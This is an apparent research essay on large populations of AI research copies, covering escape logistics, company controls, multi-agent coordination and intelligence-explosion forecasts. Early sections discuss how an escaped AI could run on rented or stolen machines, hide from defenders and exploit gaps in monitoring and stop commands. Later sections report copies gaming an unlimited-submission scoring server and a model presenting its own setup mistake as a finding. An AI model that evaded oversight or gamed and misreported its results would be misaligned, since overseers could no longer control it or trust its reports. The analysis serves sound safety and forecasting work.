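A large model is harder to move and much harder to run on scattered machines. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, Qwen's 119 gigabytes would take 16 minutes to copy. The three-terabyte file in *AI 2027* would take nearly seven hours, compared with thirty seconds over the data centre's own connection. Once copied, the model would need enough fast memory in one place to hold it. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model takes up five terabytes of memory and an H100 holds about 90 gigabytes, so loading one copy would take at least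 56 H100s.

Those chips have to exchange data for every token. Suppose an escaped AI spread the model's layers over four distant sites, and data took 50 milliseconds to travel from each site to the next. Each token would take at least a fifth of a second, so a copy could write at most five tokens a second. Dean's projected speed for copies inside the company is 230 tokens a second. The four sites could still serve many copies at once, so scattering the hardware reduces the speed of each copy more than the number of copies.

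Renting a whole cluster would avoid this problem. The cloud provider would also supply the electricity and repair the machines, so an AI with money and a convincing identity could get several of the items in the table at once. On stolen machines, the AI would depend on an owner who doesn't know it is there. A technician who replaced a failed drive or reinstalled the software could erase the copy without noticing it.

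The need to hide also limits how much work an escaped population can do. Air and colleagues list unusual chip use, large file transfers and network scanning among the signs defenders could look for, and a population doing serious research would produce at least the first two. Inside an AI company, such chip use and file transfers are normal. Commercial secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning how many copies a company runs and what they do.

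The escaped population does have one clear advantage. Once it has spread over many machines with different owners, stopping it means finding and disabling every copy.

### What research needs besides researchers

The copies need compute for experiments as well as the hardware that runs them. In early 2027, Dean's company gives 14% of its compute to experiments, equivalent to 980,000 H100s, or about two and a half times the hardware that runs the researchers. At his average 2027 cost of $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the experiment hardware would cost $14.7 billion, six times the $2.4 billion for the researchers' own chips. An escaped population that could afford only its own running costs would be unable to test its research ideas.

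Producing training data also takes hardware. A company can have one model write text and then keep only the best of it to train another. In an example for 2024, Dean supposes that OpenAI generated about 500 trillion tokens with GPT-4o to keep 30 trillion. He forecasts that in early 2027, generating such data and running the training will together take more than half of the company's compute. An escaped AI could adjust its own weights with much less hardware, but it would need chips on the company's scale to train a successor of the same kind.

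Access to the company's training process is the one item on the list that an escaped AI could not buy. Agents inside the company write code that helps build its next model. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes most of it. A change an agent makes to the training code, whether useful, mistaken or harmful, can affect the next model and then everyone who uses it. An escaped AI would have to break back into the company to have that influence.

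### What the company can take away

The company supplies all this to the copies inside it, but they depend on it completely. It can cut their power, record their work, choose their tasks and stop them, and it knows which buildings they are running in.

AI copies need electricity and chips to run, a physical limit that software can't get around. Cutting the power to a building stops every copy in it, but people have to decide to do it. Outside suppliers may also be able to shut copies down. Dean notes that OpenAI rented its chips in 2024 from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, any of which could have turned off its own machines. He expects the leading company to begin building its own data centres in late 2026, which would leave fewer outsiders able to do this.

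The company's records are useful only if someone reads them. The 300,000 researchers in Dean's forecast write about 6 trillion tokens a day. Reading it all at the speed of human thought would take about 25 million people working full-time, so the company would have to use other models as readers. Dean assumes that a model costing a tenth as much to run checks about half the text from both the researchers and customers, which leaves the rest unchecked. On that assumption, monitoring would take 1.3% of the company's compute in early 2027, though he budgets 3% in his table. Managers who want more chips for experiments can also cut the monitoring budget.

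The company's staff write the first instruction, but as agents delegate work to other agents, staff choose a shrinking share of what the agents do unless they keep reviewing the tasks. Limits on which files and machines an agent can use work only while someone maintains them and the software enforces them.

The company's most reliable control over its automated researchers is to cut the power to the building they run in, but that would also stop any training runs and customer services there. Staff would normally use a software command to stop particular agents instead, which works only if the agents cannot change the software that carries it out.

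## How thousands of copies divide and combine research work

A thousand copies with the same weights and the same instruction would do much the same work a thousand times. To get more research out of them, someone has to give the copies different parts of a problem and add what each one learns to the others' contexts. In a large population, other copies do most of this organising.

### Splitting a task and merging the results

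Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a model's training 5% cheaper. The agent reads the training code, picks six changes to test and starts a copy of itself to work on each. It is now a coordinator with six workers. Each worker gets a written instruction and its own duplicate of the code, makes its change, runs a short test and writes the result in a shared log. If two of the changes save money, the coordinator discards the other four, merges the two into the main code and tests them together, because changes that work separately can interfere with each other.

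In a team of thousands, not every agent can talk to every other. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*), or about 50 million for 10,000 agents. If every worker reports only to one coordinator, the same team has just 9,999 connections, but a single agent would struggle to read that many reports. The coordinator can instead delegate to other coordinators. If each agent delegates to twenty more, three rounds of delegation produce 8,000 workers.

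Delegation loses information because a coordinator sees only what its workers put in their reports, whereas an agent working alone has everything it has read in one context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a "coordination tax".

Human teams also split tasks, appoint coordinators and keep shared logs, but they cannot duplicate a colleague who already understands the problem. When an agent has spent six hours reading a codebase, software can start fifty copies from its context, each with a different next instruction. All fifty begin with what the first agent learned, whereas fifty new employees would each need weeks to catch up. The drawbacks are that every copy carries a long context and inherits any mistake in it. A company can also save an agent's context at intervals, so if the agent goes wrong in its fifth hour, the company can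 restart it from the context saved in the fourth.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

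OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, staff set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which ask for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a proof that they can break down. Staff gave these opposite goals to separate groups, so the company did not have to commit to one answer in advance.

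A group of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and put the new solution in their prompts. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available during the effort, whereas a human research institute could not replace all its mathematicians with better ones in the middle of a project.

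OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from every group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

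The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably wrote far more for their own work than to each other. A person working full-time would need about 2,200 years to think through that many tokens, though models often use more tokens than people do for the same job. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge.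 OpenAI denies having seen that work.

It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not report a run with the same model and fewer agents, and the related problem needed only about 100. People also made some of the important decisions, including to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

Mathematics suits large teams because one correct proof is enough and software can verify it. Thousands of failed attempts cost money but do not spoil the result. Most engineering has no equivalent test of correctness. In January 2026, Fortune reported that the coding company Cursor had run a swarm of agents for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026). The agents built a web browser that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said "kind of works".

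### Nine copies on an alignment problem

Anthropic's researchers have published more detail about a much smaller team of copies that worked on AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The copies had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker model, some of which were wrong. This imitates a problem people may one day face, which is supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

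The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a method closes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's answers has closed three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own isolated workspace, from which it could post findings to a shared forum, upload code for the others to use and send answers to a scoring server. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could compress months of research into hours, but they did not try this.

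In early trials, copies got better results when each decided what to do next than when they followed a fixed sequence of steps from idea to experiment. The sequence led them to run full experiments before they had checked the assumptions behind an idea. The researchers also compared ways of sharing findings. Copies did best when every finding was in their own workspace, where they could browse and come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. When they had to query a remote database, they mostly searched by keyword.

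The best method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the copies' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The copies had developed their methods on small models that train in under two hours, and some of their findings were specific to those models and data.

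Some copies also cheated. The scoring server accepted unlimited submissions, so a copy could change one answer, see whether the score rose and work out which answer was correct. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the copies used. An automatic score lets a team sort good ideas from bad without waiting for a person, but a flaw in the score can mislead the whole team.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five copies to fix ten known faults in small models, such as deception and leaking private information. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the copies found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the copies because they could revise their ideas and the experienced researchers could not. The shared forum seemed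 to help. One team closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score with it and 17% without it, but each condition was run only once.

### When more agents help and when they hurt

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared teams of agents with a single agent across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same. Neither the Navier–Stokes run nor Wen's experiment included such a comparison. Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who talked directly to each other, and some had both. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and the software pooled their answers.

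The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On web search, teams whose members talked directly to each other did 9% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Coordinators also caught mistakes. When agents worked separately, their errors grew 17.2-fold on the way to the final result, because nobody checked their work before combining it. A coordinator cut this to 4.4-fold.

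Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks, so teams may become less useful for today's work even as they make harder work possible. These patterns are only tendencies, since the statistical model behind them explains 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it.

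The fixed budget in Kim's experiments makes the results look worse than they would inside a company, because each new agent left fewer tokens for the others. A company with spare chips can give every new agent a full budget, and then the main question is whether the agent's work is worth the cost of running it. But more tokens would not remove the difficulty with planning, where each step has to wait for the one before it.

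Wu and colleagues instead varied the size of the team, having between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, and counting the tokens they used. For most of the applications, the average per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Wu and colleagues call eight the most efficient size, but tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency. Each agent may use fewer tokens simply because it has less of the application to build. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. A larger team would be worth the extra tokens only if it worked faster or better, which the token count doesn't measure.

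### Shared blind spots

Two copies with the same instruction do not write the same text, because the software chooses each token partly at random. But they have the same training, so they tend to favour the same ideas and overlook the same problems.

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies without assigning them directions, and the copies soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. When the researchers gave each of another nine copies a different, loosely worded direction, the copies kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and ended with a higher score. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance did not work, because the list was also full of self-training ideas.

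Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence among the 1,601 methods their copies proposed. Of the methods for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, 98% used the same basic technique. Yet the teams with a wider range of ideas did no better, and giving five copies five different ideas from human researchers did not help either.

The two studies' results may differ because Chen's copies began by reading the published research, which already contained techniques that worked. On some faults, they also switched to another technique when it scored better. Convergence does little harm if the favourite idea is good and scores would soon show if it weren't. It is more dangerous when a team has to find an approach that nobody has published, or when nothing measures whether its approach is working.

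Shared blind spots also weaken checking. Suppose every reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a program. If ten reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that all ten miss a given error is about one in ten million. But if the reviewers are copies that share a blind spot covering 15% of all errors, they will all miss that 15%, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand.

The same problem limits how much a company gains by averaging many copies' estimates, for example of how well an experiment will turn out. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then n copies are worth only this many independent estimators:

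n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and adding more copies never gets the total above ten.

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to develop the methods and to look for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, so one copy can catch another cheating. But if the model fails to recognize some kind of cheating, the count excludes it.

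A mixed team of the same size would share fewer blind spots. Ten thousand human researchers have different teachers, experience and habits, and some would object to an idea that the others liked. But a company hiring that many people soon runs out of the best ones, while its ten-thousandth copy is as able as its first. Copies are therefore well suited to work with clear instructions and a reliable test, such as making code run faster. The mixed team has more of an advantage in choosing what to study and noticing shared mistakes. But people follow fashions too, and Chen's copies converged largely on techniques that human researchers had made popular.

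The easiest remedy is to give copies different prompts, as Wen and colleagues did with their research directions and OpenAI did with the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another model judged new. The new methods did as well as the usual ones or better on the scores the copies were trying to raise. In a separate test of behaviour, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

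A company could go further and fine-tune groups of copies on different material. This extra training changes the copies' habits themselves, but it makes the population more expensive to run. Each fully fine-tuned variant has its own weights and must be loaded separately, so its copies cannot share a batch with the rest. Engineers can reduce the cost by training small sets of additional weights that work on top of a shared model.

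Mixing models from different developers should help more because their training differs more, but developers train on much of the same public text, so the models probably share some blind spots. A company may also be reluctant to let a rival's model work on its secret research. In both Anthropic studies, all the researchers on each team used the same model, so neither study tested a mixed team.

### What each copy lacks

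Some weaknesses appear in every leading model, and neither better teamwork nor a mixture of models would easily remove them. Epoch AI looked for such weaknesses by giving models its own employees' work. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks, including designing research projects, making graphics and studying data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

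Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the points on Epoch AI's marking scheme. A score of 100% would mean the company could hand the task over to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that every piece of work scoring 65% would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. The models Epoch AI evaluated did better at coding and data analysis. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

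In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results.

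These scores are for one agent working alone, and a team would probably fix some of the faults. A second copy told to check the set-up for errors might well have noticed the low token limit. A company could also run a task a hundred times and keep the best attempt, but someone would have to identify it. Hong found that the models preferred their own work to better work by people, so the copies may not be reliable judges.

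## How much faster research goes with more copies

A company that replaced each of its researchers with 900 equally able copies would not make progress 900 times faster. The copies would duplicate some work and spend time waiting, which together cause the parallelisation penalty, and they would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Economists have studied these losses in human research for decades, and AI forecasters use the economists' equations to estimate how much a population of automated researchers would add.

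Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives one of the fullest estimates. A software intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips. Software here includes algorithms, training data, scaffolding and anything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. The estimate assumes AI that can replace every researcher in the company, which no current model can do.

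### The model

Forethought's model has three main quantities. S is the level of the company's AI software, and it doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips. L is cognitive labour, the total amount of research work. C is experiment compute. Together they determine how fast the software improves:

growth rate of S = constant × L^(αλ) × C^((1 − α)λ) × S^(−β)

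The parameter α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute, and at 0.5 the two matter equally. The parallelisation penalty, λ, sets how much efficiency is lost when more research is done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling raises it by only 41%.

The last parameter, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Computer chips are a well-studied example. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Thorstad cites research showing that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. Forethought's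 model includes this decline, so the disagreement is over whether the supply of research labour can grow fast enough to make up for it.

### When progress speeds up by itself

Better AI software does little to increase the number of human researchers. Once AI does the research, better software means more labour, because the same chips can run more copies or better ones. The model therefore sets L in proportion to S. With experiment compute fixed, the equation becomes:

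growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ − β)

If αλ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If αλ is smaller, progress slows down. Forethought expresses the comparison as a ratio:

r = αλ ÷ β

The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good, which supplies four times the labour for the next round. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when r is 1, and slows when r is below 1.

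Researchers can use this definition to estimate r from history, and such an estimate is the main argument of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. According to Epoch AI, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months. The cost of running one has halved about every four months, though part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

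Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so αλ is 0.3 and r is 1.2. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(−0.05), or about 97%, as long as the one before. This acceleration is gentle, but if it went on forever, the doubling times would add up to a finite total and the software would become infinitely good on a particular date. To rule this out, the model has a ceiling on how good software can get. With every doubling, r falls by an equal amount until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r drops to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on.

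### The numbers

Forethought supposes that 30 copies replace each human researcher and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900. It collects several estimates of how much faster software would then improve.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Researchers' guesses about the total effect | 10 times |
| Researchers' guesses about each source of gain, combined | 28 times |
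| Researchers' guesses about working with less compute | 21 times |
| The economic model, with number and speed kept apart | 15 times |

Despite these figures, Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements, so full automation would add less than the estimates suggest.

The value of r takes more guesswork. Epoch AI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises this to 2.8 because efficiency gains also allow more capable models, and then to about 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer move to new scales of hardware, where improvements are easy to find. Finally, it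 lowers the figure to 1.2 because ideas would be harder to find by 2030. This is its median estimate, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

The median is so close to 1 that leaving out one adjustment, the increase for improvements made after the main stage of training, lowers it below 1, to about 0.8. At that value, progress would jump once and then slow down.

Forethought ran many simulations with different input values. In about 60% of them, software improvements alone produced at least three years of AI progress in one year. In about 20%, they produced ten years or more. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to the first ChatGPT.

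These percentages depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half, so getting three years of overall progress in one year from software alone takes six years of software progress. Ten years of overall progress in one year takes twenty. A range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with equal probability for each doubling, gives a 60% chance that it is at least six and a 17% chance that it is at least twenty. The simulations came out at 57% and 18%. The feedback loop speeds progress up in some runs and slows it down in others, and the effects seem to cancel on these two measures. Someone who expects an initial speed-up of three should therefore expect much less than the headline result, even if r is a little above 1.

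The simulations also leave out pauses for people to check the work, which would slow progress, and growth in the number of chips, which would speed it up.

### Number against speed

In the growth equation, λ applies to all research input, so 900 times the labour has the same effect however the company divides it between more copies and faster ones. At Forethought's median values, this gives 900^0.3, or 7.7 times the progress. But the penalty comes from people or copies working at the same time, and one very fast researcher has no colleagues whose work it might duplicate. Forethought's estimate of 15 in the table therefore applies λ only to the number of copies. If n copies replace each researcher and each works at v times human speed, then:

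speed-up = (n^λ × v)^α

Setting both α and λ to 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple. Every row of this table has 900 times the original labour.

| Replacement for each researcher | Calculation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | (900^0.5 × 1)^0.5 | 5.5 times |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | (30^0.5 × 30)^0.5 | 12.8 times |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | (1 × 900)^0.5 | 30 times |

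With these values, doubling the speed of the copies is worth as much as quadrupling their number. But faster copies use the chips less efficiently, so a company that speeds up its copies can run fewer of them. Romeo Dean's forecast for early 2027 has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second each. The same chips could instead run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second, or 4,000 copies at 1,350. By the formula, Dean's combination would produce about 45% more progress than the slowest of these settings and about 20% more than the fastest.

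Nobody has measured λ for a large population of copies, so Forethought's 0.6 is an assumption. The real value could be higher, because every extra copy is as able as the first, or lower, because copies share blind spots and so duplicate more work.

The formula also overestimates the benefit of speed if the copies spend their time waiting. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person can plan a training run in minutes, but its faster thinking doesn't shorten the time the chips take to complete the run.

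### Experiments as the bottleneck

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current and former researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies working 30 times as fast. With 900 times the labour and the same experiment compute, each hour of research work would have a 900th as much compute. Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit. Their estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace.

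They also suggested ways to learn more from each experiment. Copies could catch subtle mistakes before a run starts, watch the run constantly and stop it early if it is failing. They could test more ideas on small models, where writing the code usually costs more than running it. Some work needs little compute, such as improving scaffolding or training specialised versions of an existing model.

The researchers disagreed about how far small experiments can replace large ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped the much smaller GPT-2. A company that tested the method only on small models could have discarded it.

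Five people are a small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. The scenario was also optimistic, since the company had enough extra chips to run all the copies on top of a normal supply that kept growing. In a real company, the copies and the experiments compete for chips.

The growth equation makes a more basic assumption, that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, though less and less efficiently. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Forethought's equation sets it to 1 and notes that this is an important assumption. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are more like bread and filling in a sandwich, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. For σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the research input is:

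1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ L + 0.5 ÷ C)

If L and C both start at 1 and L rises to 900 while C stays at 1, the input rises from 1 to 1.998. Even infinite labour could only double it. In Forethought's version, the same increase in labour raises the input thirtyfold. Thorstad makes a similar point that if a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast.

The available data do not settle the value of σ. Figures on staff and computing at leading AI companies are patchy and include a lot of guesswork, and they support opposite answers. Labour seems to replace compute easily if experiments of any size are equally useful, but hardly at all if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

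According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote in 2025 that they doubted a software explosion could continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought expects it to continue for several further factors of ten. One reason it gives is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If researchers halve the computing power needed to train a model, they can test twice as many ideas on models of that quality. This argument is weaker if an important idea must be tested at the largest scale the company can manage, because greater efficiency then doesn't make room for more tests.

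Forethought also argues that a limited number of large experiments need not stop progress. The largest training runs have grown as fast as companies' computing power, so companies have never been able to run many more experiments of that size, yet their software kept improving. This is a good argument, but those companies were constantly moving to larger scales, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not have that help.

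Some algorithms become useful only at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a change in model design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Anyone measuring at the larger scale would credit the researchers with the whole gain, although much of it came from the extra chips. On fixed hardware, that part of the progress would disappear. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

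Better training data may account for more of the gains in training efficiency than better algorithms do. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Copies can collect, filter and write data, so the finding does not rule out fast progress. But producing good data can take a lot of compute, and Forethought acknowledges that its model might be too optimistic for this reason.

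Training each new generation of models also takes months, which could slow a feedback loop that otherwise runs in weeks. The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making the models better. When Forethought added this to the simulations, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed.

### A ceiling on parallel work

A constant λ means that more copies always help. With α and λ at 0.5, each 16-fold increase in the population doubles the rate of progress, however large the population already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right for very large populations. No number of engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in order.

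Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a limit to the standard model:

effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that can be used at once)

How much can be used at once depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools for dividing work, carrying it out and combining the results. Examples include software that coordinates teams of agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at the same time.

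The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the supply of automated research, Forethought's conclusion stands. If they fall behind the supply but still improve faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

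Adding copies can probably speed up AI research only up to a limit. Training a model takes many steps that must happen in order, and more chips do not shorten them, though faster chips would. The copies also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them, which is harder with a million copies than with a hundred. Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with AI copies could bring a large one-time gain, because copies may be easier to coordinate than people, but he does not expect it to remove the limit.

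If a company reached the point where more copies added nothing, it could run fewer copies at higher speed, so speed becomes more valuable when extra copies add little. Running copies faster works well for thinking and writing code, but the chips' memory limits how fast each copy can run, and faster copies do not shorten a training run. The company could also make each copy better at choosing experiments, which would raise output without adding copies. Trammell accepts that smarter copies would speed up research, apart from any effect of their number.

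Nobody yet knows where the limit is. A population of 10,000 might be far below it or already above it for some kinds of work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. The experiment would also give an estimate of λ.

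### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes research speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments. In the scenario, it starts at 1.5 in early 2026 and then climbs steeply.

| Month of 2027 | AI doing the research | Multiplier |
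|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, in teams under human researchers | 3 |
| March | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | 4 |
| June | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 |
| September | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed | 50 |
| December | AI better than people at every mental task | 2,000 |

More copies explain very little of this rise. Between March and September, the population grows by half and the copies' speed rises from 30 to 50 times human speed. In the formula with α and λ at 0.5, those changes would raise progress by about 43%, but the multiplier rises more than twelvefold. Nearly all of the increase must come from better researchers, a larger share of compute for experiments and automating jobs that people still did in March. In the scenario, Agent-3 writes code better than any person but is worse at choosing what to study ("research taste"). Even in June, removing the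 remaining human researchers would slow the work by half. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms. In June, a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole about fivefold, because the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of 2,000 also doesn't mean 2,000 years of discoveries in one year, because progress would level off once researchers reached the limits of what was possible. In *AI 2027*'s example, a multiplier of 100 might halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every 3.65 days instead of every year, and researchers would reach those limits within weeks, after five or ten halvings.

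The later figures in this 2025 forecast depend on each new model being a much better researcher than the last, and nobody has yet observed models improving at research this quickly.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic gives some evidence for the lower end of the table. Its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest steady rate reached before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. If half of progress normally comes from chips, and chips keep improving at their usual rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. That is the *AI 2027* multiplier for January 2027. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might meet this definition "imminently". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met it.

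Cotra's reading relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusually deep access to the company, but the public version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

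The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output is public, but it does not imply an equal rise in research output. In the METR note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code means coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's productivity. The shortage of experiment compute still limits how much this gain speeds up progress.

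Anthropic's faster progress may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing comment thread by a pseudonymous machine-learning writer, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That was when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were then too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI ability sped up at about that time, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a single speed-up of similar size, but in late 2025. Reasoning models could have caused that one too, only later, with agents adding little. Both may have contributed, and the public data is not enough to separate their effects.

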